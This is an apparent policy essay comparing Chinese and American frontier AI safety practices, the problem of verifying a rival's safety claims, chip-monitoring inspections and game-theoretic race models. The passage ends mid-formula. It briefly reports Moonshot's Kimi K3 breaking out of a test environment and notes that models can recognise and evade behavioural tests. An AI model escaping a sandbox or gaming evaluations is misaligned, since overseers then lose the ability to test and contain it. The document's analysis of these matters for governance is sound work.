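Some people in China do work on catastrophic risk, despite the low grades for Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about the results. The commitments closely resemble those that Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul seven months before. One of the Index's reviewers called the commitments signed by companies without a published framework "generic and used only as a reference". SemiAnalysis's count suggests that the promise of openness has had little effect so far.

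In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks that developers should manage, but companies are not legally required to follow it. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the country presented to foreign governments in early 2025. The association is a network of existing universities and laboratories rather than a single agency with its own large staff.

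Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, found that China's output of technical papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in the year to mid-2025. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists take the subject seriously, but weaker evidence that developers do, because universities can publish alignment research that no company applies to its models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which ran some of the comparisons of misbehaviour across countries, is a state-backed institute, not one of the companies whose products lead the Chinese market.

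The companies themselves began to change in the second half of 2026. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy on the most serious risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as the key dangers, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers. The summer Index gave DeepSeek a failing grade partly because it had no such framework, so that grade is now out of date. The framework is only a plan, though, and DeepSeek has had little time to follow it.

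Three other Chinese companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, recently released models with reduced hacking abilities, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. These steps have a commercial downside, because customers like capable models. But they came shortly before or after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been protecting their foreign sales as much as the public.

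### Why the gap exists

The evidence suggests that Chinese developers publish much less about safety than the three leading American ones, and that the safeguards on Chinese models are easier to bypass. People explain these differences in several ways, and which explanation is correct affects what we should expect from a Chinese developer that catches up.

Perhaps Chinese companies test less because their models are less dangerous. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, and a company has less reason to test for dangerous hacking ability if its model can barely hack. If this were the main explanation, Chinese companies would start testing properly when their models reached the same level. The recent steps on hacking fit that prediction. So does a remark by Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, quoted by Ding and Anderson, that models will soon reach the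 point "where it’s actually possible to do harm". Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

But lower capability can't explain everything. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Opus 4.6 was one of the American models in CAISI's safeguard tests, and GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards on biology than those models did. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when its best model was far weaker than anything Zhipu or DeepSeek sells today.

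A more sympathetic explanation is that Chinese developers are short of computing power and money, which could well account for their thinner testing and lack of expensive outer defences. A company with few chips must choose between training its next model and testing the current one, and screening every request uses computing power continuously. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it lacked chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

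American restrictions on buying chips can't explain missing documents, since writing a policy that protects employees who report dangers takes no chips. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy when the summer Index came out. No Chinese company had, but neither had xAI, which doesn't face these restrictions and still scored below Zhipu and Alibaba overall.

The word "safety" also covers different things in the two countries. Chinese law requires AI companies to control political content, so a safety team in Beijing may spend much of its time on answers about Taiwan or the Communist Party. An American reviewer would give it little credit for this work. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent when questioned in English. Chinese officials are also concerned about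 ordinary faults, which compete for safety teams' attention. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state project to measure safety, where the stated concerns include false answers and leaks of personal or company data. These demands could explain a shortage of work on catastrophic risks even at a company with a large safety team. Nobody has published figures on how Chinese safety teams divide their time, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between Chinese and American developers these demands explain.

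Language is the easiest explanation to test. If Chinese companies wrote up their safety work only in Chinese, foreign graders might miss it, and the gap in documents would be smaller than it appears. The gap in safeguards would remain, because whether a model gives dangerous help doesn't depend on what its developer has published. But the language of the test could still affect the results. Kimi K2 Thinking behaved very differently in Chinese and English, so a developer that had trained its model to refuse harmful requests mainly in Chinese might look careless when the model was tested in English. Giving the same malicious requests in both languages would show whether this is happening.

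The remaining explanation is that Chinese companies care less about safety. This is consistent with everything the other explanations don't cover, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Low concern would explain the missing policies and the weak safeguards at companies that could afford better ones. It would explain xAI's record equally well, since the Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A Chinese company that waits for the government to act may be politically cautious rather than indifferent to danger, because publicly warning that your industry could cause a catastrophe is riskier in China than in California.

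Outsiders can therefore say with some confidence that neither translation nor lower capability fully explains the gap in safeguards. Nobody can yet tell how much of the gap comes from scarce chips and how much from low concern. One test would be to watch safety work at a Chinese developer that suddenly gets many more chips. If it tests its next model much more thoroughly, a lack of chips was probably limiting its safety work. If it only trains a bigger model, the cause was probably low concern.

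## Safety claims that a rival state cannot check

A Chinese developer that did as much safety work as Anthropic would still struggle to prove it to the American government. Some people think this is reason enough to care who trains a frontier model. The government can send investigators to a company in San Francisco, subpoena its documents and listen to employees who think their managers are hiding something. It can do none of this in Hangzhou, where it has to take the company's word. American officials might therefore prefer an American developer even if a Chinese one were equally careful, because they would be more likely to notice if the American one stopped being careful.

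A foreign government's inability to see inside a laboratory limits what its officials know, but it doesn't make the laboratory more dangerous, so it doesn't establish that the risk itself depends on who trains the model. Checking can lower the risk, though, because a government that finds a fault can order the company to fix it, and a company that expects inspectors has a reason not to cut corners.

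### What a claim is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is careful, and the developer then publishes a report saying its new model is safe. If 95 percent of careful developers and 80 percent of careless ones would publish such a report, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(careful | claim) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

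The official's confidence rises by only four points because most careless developers would make the same claim. Now suppose the developer passes an inspection that 95 percent of careful developers and 10 percent of careless ones would pass:

P(careful | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 90%.

These figures are invented, but they show why even many published safety reports can fail to persuade a sceptic. Inspections also bring people with different starting opinions closer together. An official who begins at 70 percent for an American developer and 30 percent for a Chinese one would move to about 73 and 34 percent if both published claims, and to about 96 and 80 percent if both passed inspections. The inspections would shrink the gap from 40 points to about 15.

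Silence can be more informative than a safety claim, depending on how often developers normally publish. In the first example, only 5 percent of careful developers would publish nothing, so silence would lower the official's confidence that a developer is careful from 50 to 20 percent. If only 10 percent of careful developers and 5 percent of careless ones ever published, silence would lower that confidence by only about one point. China Economic Review reported that Chinese companies published matching safety results for just 31 of 857 models, which is strong evidence of carelessness only if careful developers normally publish such results.

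An inspection reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. Suppose careful developers lose control of a system 10 percent of the time and careless ones 40 percent, as in the earlier example of moderately hard alignment. If a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, the risk is 25 percent. After the inspection, the risk is about 13 percent for a developer that passes and 38 percent for one that fails, but the average is still 25 percent. If the government forbids developers that fail from training the system, the average falls to about 7 percent.

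### How much governments can check at home

The US government currently has little power to restrict AI developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the two governments' AI agencies, notes that CAISI does not license models or control their release. All its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government access up to 30 days before release, mainly to test the models' hacking ability, but developers can decline. Politics also interferes with the testing. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

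The American government can still learn things about its own companies that no foreign government could. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Chinese government could not run that test on Claude. If American officials wanted to run it on Kimi, they could not ask engineers at Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops it, for help.

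China's government has more legal power over its developers. Companies must register AI models and get official approval before release, but the law doesn't require them to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that the rules mostly target political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders. According to Asia Society, Beijing lacks an agency with clear authority to evaluate the dangers of frontier models. Chinese officials could force a company to allow an inspection, but they might not know which dangers to check for.

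So the home government has an advantage, but a smaller one than the argument implies. If 70 percent of careless developers could pass a weak inspection, a pass would raise an official's confidence that a developer is careful from 50 percent to only about 58 percent, making it little better as evidence than a published claim.

Foreign governments also have evidence beyond a rival's own claims. They can use satellites and spies, and they can test any model whose weights a company has published. American officials have examined DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models on their own machines, while Chinese officials can't do the same with Claude. Such testing helps only after a model is released, and it reveals little about a system that escapes during training or about what the company knew and left out of its report.

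Whistleblowers can also give foreign officials some of the missing information, though more easily in the United States than in China. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's response to COVID-19, that Beijing would shut outsiders out after a major security incident rather than share what had happened, but this is a guess from one precedent.

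### The same complaint from Beijing

Chinese officials have the same problem with American models that Washington has with Chinese ones. On 28 September 2026, Liu Chong published an article on the new AI talks between the two governments. He directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese summary of a South China Morning Post report published the next day, Liu complains that most advanced American models are closed, so people outside the companies can hardly judge the risks, and he calls on the companies to disclose more. The Korean news agency Newspim reports that he wants American companies to take the lead in this.

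Liu has a point. American companies publish more about safety than Chinese ones, but their reports are only claims, and Beijing has no more reason to believe Anthropic's than Washington has to believe DeepSeek's. But asking the Americans to go first also suits China, since Chinese companies would have more catching up to do if everyone had to disclose the results of tests for catastrophic risks.

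Liu also proposes that the two countries agree on how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, what behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. These definitions matter because inspectors cannot report a violation until both governments agree on what one is. Neither country would have to share its models' parameters or core technology. Liu is an arms control specialist. In a 2024 essay, which Sinification translated as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, he drew encouragement from what Moscow and Washington had achieved during the Cold War.

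Other Chinese figures are more suspicious. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Chinese-language World Journal reported that Wu Xinbo of Fudan University warned that Washington might be proposing talks as another way to delay China's progress. He saw no sign that the Americans intended to slow their own progress.

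### Chips and buildings

Some claims are much easier to check than others. The ratings in this table are judgments about what a suspicious foreign government could establish.

| Claim by a developer or its government | Possible evidence | Strength today |
|---|---|---|
| We have no large secret data centre | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| We aren't training a bigger model at our declared sites | Inspectors, cameras, power and network readings | Potentially good, but needs access |
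| We have stopped research on better training methods | Informants, interviews, code reviews | Poor for small secret teams |
| Our released model refuses dangerous requests | Direct tests of the model | Fair |
| Our model has the goals we intended | Behavioural tests, study of its internal workings | Very weak |

Chips and power use are easiest to check because they leave physical traces. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They think inspectors could do the first two with today's technology. Few companies make advanced chips or the machines used to manufacture them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. There they could install cameras, measure power and network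 traffic, and rerun parts of a training job to check whether the developer had described it honestly. They could also cut the power if doubts remained.

Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, largely because of their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could finish the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run from the earlier example in about two months. Half as many chips could finish it in about four months, in a building that satellites might miss.

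Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, which located data centres holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch used only public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous system requires, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two kinds of enforcement do.

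Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions cover only the technology, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Sovereignty problems could prevent inspections altogether. A camera in a Chinese data centre is useful to Washington only if Beijing allows it in and trusts that it is used only for inspection.

### Research and the people who do it

A small team with few chips could also find a better way to train models, then use it to get more out of a larger cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research under an international halt. It cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher works at MIRI, which favours such a halt, but knows of no method that could reliably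 find all clusters that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are meant to find or deter secret projects, twelve to watch organisations that have declared themselves, five to check what known chips are doing, and three to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. They range from polygraphs, whose reliability scientists have not established, to full-time auditors inside AI companies, similar to the resident inspectors that America's nuclear regulator has kept at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

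Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find a secret project. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to focus on. Governments could pay informants, as the American financial regulator does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. They could also offer asylum to informants and their families, which would matter more to an engineer in Beijing than to one in California.

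But whistleblowing works only while AI research needs many people. If AI systems could do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a few trusted staff, so hardly anyone could report it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. Scher acknowledges that the tools for finding them could also help governments spy on their citizens or suppress legitimate research. A state that already monitors its people closely could easily put these tools to other uses.

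### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Rival states have checked each other's most dangerous weapons before. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their capacity to launch nuclear weapons. Scher notes that a series of such treaties let each side watch the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, though no state has used this right.

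An earlier nuclear treaty banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. This was a good test because an American and a Russian could read the same number even if they disagreed about everything else.

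No comparable check exists for a model's goals. Researchers are trying to translate the internal workings of models into terms people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Tests of behaviour can be unreliable because a model may recognise them. An inspector could count a developer's safety staff and the days it spent on testing, but the developer might ignore the findings. The inspector also couldn't measure the computing power used for safety just by watching the chips, because safety research and ordinary research use the same ones.

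Inspecting alignment work more closely would also reveal secrets, because an inspector who studied a company's training code to see how it made a model honest would also learn how it made the model capable. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen the code and report only possible violations to inspectors. Both governments would then have to trust the screening system, which could make mistakes or be tricked. The nuclear precedent is therefore more encouraging for an agreement to stop large training runs than for one to do them carefully.

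### Why an agreement may run out of time

Even an agreement to stop may become harder to check every month, because cheating would take less time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause the development of frontier AI. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. But computing power in the model keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that began cheating after two years would have 16 times as much and could catch up in less than six months.

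As a pause goes on, the follower needs less time to catch up, so inspectors have less time to find a secret project. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding it in any given month, they would have a 72 percent chance of finding it within 12 months, but only about 45 percent within 5.7 months. To deter cheating, the countries would have to pay for more inspections. In Gan's main example, the follower can catch up in less than about 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating.

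Better terms can postpone that date. If both countries also did matching safety research and could verify it, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. All these limits fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case.

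The exact dates mean little, because Gan assumed what each country stood to gain and chose the other numbers to illustrate one scenario. The model also leaves out the possibility that inspections might harm a country's security by exposing its secrets, which would make an agreement harder to sustain. A more robust result is that an agreement should last longer if it also limits chip production, because cheating gets faster if chips keep accumulating while development stops.

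### Promises about how a government will use AI

A rival's intentions are at least as hard to check as its safety work. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Those countries would have trouble verifying American assurances, just as Washington has trouble verifying the claims of Chinese developers.

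A president could easily make a public promise, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. Patell and Guest add that restraint today is weak evidence of how a country would behave if AI freed it from most outside pressure, and that a new president might have different aims. These problems are worst if the other country is sure both that the United States will get a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. If the other country doubts either, partial reassurance might be enough to stop it from starting a war.

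American companies can't easily escape these suspicions by being private. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, by seeing the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Many Americans think the same way about Chinese companies. In both cases, a company's safety record does little to reassure people who mainly fear its government.

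### Distrust or better checks

Governments differ in which developers they can check. A Brazilian official can subpoena neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek, so the argument from home oversight gives Brazil no reason to prefer either. It gives American and Chinese officials a reason to prefer their own countries' developers, and both could be reasoning correctly. However, if both governments act on that preference by pushing their own developers ahead, neither will be able to check the other's.

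A state's inability to check a rival developer's safety claims is not evidence that the developer is careless. An official who thinks the developer is 50 percent likely to be careful, and learns nothing more, should still think so. The test results and missing documents from Chinese companies may justify a lower starting estimate. In that case, the lack of inspections harms a company that has improved, because it cannot convincingly show that it has. This supports caution about Chinese developers' claims, but the distrust has to be based on the test results and missing documents.

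The argument is most persuasive when it rests on the home government's ability to stop a dangerous project, since in the earlier example most of the benefit of inspection came from stopping developers that failed it. But American regulators mostly lack that power, and they would need it before it could be a reason to trust American companies. Beijing can already block a release, though it would need better tests to use that power well.

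Better verification would help both governments more than general suspicion. Whistleblower channels and interviews with researchers need little new technology, but methods of checking what chips are doing need years of work before they are reliable. So far Washington has agreed to exchange testing practices and warnings of serious incidents with Beijing, World Journal reports, but has promised no limits that inspectors could check.

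Spending on verification would achieve the most where inspectors can measure something, such as the number of chips, electricity use or the size of training runs. An American inspector would need a scientific advance, as well as a treaty, to confirm that a Chinese model has safe goals. Today the inspector couldn't confirm this even for an American model, with access to every document and employee at the company that trained it.

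## Whether fewer frontier developers make coordination easier

Because governments can check so little about a developer, having fewer developers to check might help. Some supporters of chip denial make a similar argument, which doesn't depend on Chinese companies being careless or dishonest. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter post for people who work on AI policy, argues that the risk of extinction grows as powerful AI spreads and that chip controls slow the spread. It compares the controls to keeping nuclear weapons from more countries.

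Having fewer frontier developers could make coordination easier because an agreement to limit frontier AI would have fewer parties. It could also reduce the pressure on each developer to skimp on safety to stay ahead. Neither effect depends much on nationality, so closing an American developer would help about as much as closing an equally capable Chinese one.

### Fewer parties to an agreement

The eight companies in the earlier table of leading developers, plus xAI, form 36 pairs, and any pair might fall out or suspect each other of cheating. Five companies would form ten pairs, and two would form one. If each party to an agreement has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that everyone does is 63 percent for nine parties, 77 percent for five and 90 percent for two.

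But the parties to an agreement can be governments instead of companies. A government can bind every developer on its territory by law, so an agreement between the United States and China would have two parties whether China had four frontier developers or one. Denying China chips would reduce the number of governments that had to agree only if China could no longer build frontier models at all. Congress could then limit frontier AI without a treaty, and American officials could inspect or close every frontier developer. This is the most attractive version of the argument, but it may not hold for long, because a country without the best chips can still reach a given capability later, as chips and training methods improve. The United States would then need that country's agreement.

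Six American companies were few enough to agree on audits, but they did not agree to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of several American companies said they supported slowing the frontier, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

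Competition law is one obstacle. A group of companies small enough to agree on a slower pace could also agree on higher prices, and Gan notes that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

### How a race erodes safety

Most formal work on the pressure to cut safety builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

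Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

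s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and a runner-up's enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.40, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The calculation uses the runner-up's enmity because the runner-up decides whether to gamble.

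The number of teams matters because it affects the gap between the top two. If n teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into n + 1 pieces, one of which is this gap, and each piece has an average length of 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the leader's average safety is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the average risk is n/(n + 1), or two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), which holds when μ is no greater than e. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

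| Teams | Risk, capabilities known, enmity 1 | Risk, capabilities known, enmity 0.5 | Risk, capabilities unknown, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 80% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 89% |

The model assumes that a winner without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts and are more useful for comparing scenarios. When enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, going from nine teams to five reduces the risk by 7 percentage points, and going from five to two reduces it by 17. Halving the enmity among five teams helps about as much as removing three of them. If a policy cut the number of teams from five to two but doubled their enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at about 67 percent.

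### Denying chips to the runner-up

Chip denial could make the leader safer by widening the gap, or less safe by increasing the runner-up's enmity. Suppose an American developer leads a Chinese one by 0.2, and the Chinese developer's enmity is 0.5. If chip denial widens the gap to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the leader's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.60. But if enmity also rises above 0.75, the leader becomes less safe than it was before the denial. At an enmity of 0.9, for example, its safety is 0.33. Nobody has measured the gap or the enmity for real developers, so we can't tell from this example whether actual chip controls have helped, but a longer lead alone wouldn't show that they have.

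The formula also assumes that the leader spends its whole lead on safety, which real leaders may not do.

A developer that falls behind may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' behaviour depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. This is suggestive at best, because the race was short and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. The players also risked only their own losses. In a real race, a reckless developer would endanger everyone else too, so it would bear only part of the harm.

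Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. They also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, so a merger could reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. Excluding a team also reduces the number, but gives the excluded team a grievance. The two policies have the same effect in the model if we consider only n, the number of teams.

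### Most of the leading developers are American

The leader's safety depends on the gap to its closest rival. When the leader is an American company, that rival is usually another American company, as in Artificial Analysis's October 2026 ranking. If Anthropic is the runner-up to OpenAI, setting DeepSeek back by a year does not change the gap in the formula.

A supporter of chip denial can reply that enmity between rival states is much greater than enmity between two companies in San Francisco. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if enmity varies. The leader has to keep its safety below Δ/e for each rival, so the rival with the smallest ratio sets the limit. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.3, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The limits are 0.33 and 0.30, so the Chinese rival sets the limit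 even though it is further behind.

Even then, denial helps only a little. If it pushes the Chinese rival back to 0.4 without increasing its enmity, the leader's safety rises only from 0.30 to 0.33, because the American rival then becomes the limit. Any further gain would require slowing competition among the American companies, which the US government could regulate directly.

Gan's model shows how dangerous that competition could be even without a foreign rival. It covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that moves faster knows less about safety when it reaches dangerous capabilities, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins them all. But moving faster also improves its chance of winning a large commercial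 prize.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |
| One of three labs slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from whom it could win the prize. With two labs, a lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the takeoff) by at least 0.05. This threshold rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four. Under a common rule that sets one pace to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the threshold is 0.0025.

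Gan assumed the 75 percent risk for three labs, taking the figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that the danger at a given common speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, although total risk still rises with the number of labs in a version where each lab adds its own danger. The differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. Going from three labs to two lowers risk by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to a common rule lowers it by 69. If this is even roughly right, the number of developers matters much less than whether anyone can make them slow down together.

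### Fewer developers or fewer chips

Chip controls can reduce a developer's computing power without forcing it out of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes a disaster more likely, which supports the basic claim that fewer developers would be safer.

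But giving each firm fewer resources is not always safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but how they affect the risk once it arrives depends on the number of firms. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but with more than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

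The effect of resources on the risk reverses at this critical number. In some markets, especially those with few firms, more resources can improve safety because each firm can do both safety and capability work. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Chip denial may do the opposite, leaving the same number of developers but giving some of them fewer resources. The result concerns resources per firm across a whole industry, so it may not apply when only some firms lose resources. Still, it fits the possibility that Chinese companies test their models less because they are short of chips.

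### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their own surprise, that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than watching a rival win, so the team gains se × ε/μ. Against that, it loses ε/n, because its own victory has become slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

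s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, safety is 0.50, compared with an average of 0.33 when capabilities are known.

If teams know only their own capability, having more of them can even be safer. Suppose μ is 5, so that differences in skill matter far more than cutting corners, and enmity is 0.5. The risk then falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, though it is small in both cases. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

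Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change their speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If λ measures the danger of racing, the results are:

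- λ below (1 − g)(α − β): the firms race, and permanent restraint from an equal start cannot last;
- λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α: either racing or restraint can last;
- λ above (1 − g)α: restraint can last, but all-out racing cannot.

In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. They set λ at 0.9, where both firms would do better if they both kept pace with safety. They might race anyway, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead to its rival. Reducing the number of developers to two therefore doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate.

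Secrecy makes restraint harder at intermediate levels of danger. If a firm can hide a new model for six months before releasing it, and g is 0.5, it can cheat and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Restraint lasts only if rivals can detect cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by putting outside evaluators inside the companies to track secret models.

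The two models reach different conclusions because developers use information differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its safety once, so the runner-up can use the scores only to judge whether a gamble could succeed. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond to cheating. Openness is therefore more useful when developers have some restraint to enforce, and may be harmful when they don't. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But evaluators would have much more trouble getting into the other country's laboratories, so two American developers could probably cooperate in this way more easily than an American and a Chinese one.

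### A pause between unequal states

Would a state that denial has left behind agree to stop? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, or pause to make it safe. They argue that pausing can be in a state's own interest if it thinks losing control would be bad enough. When winning means everything and there is little technical uncertainty, a state prefers to pause alongside its rival if

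C > 5.2 × q − 1 (approximately),

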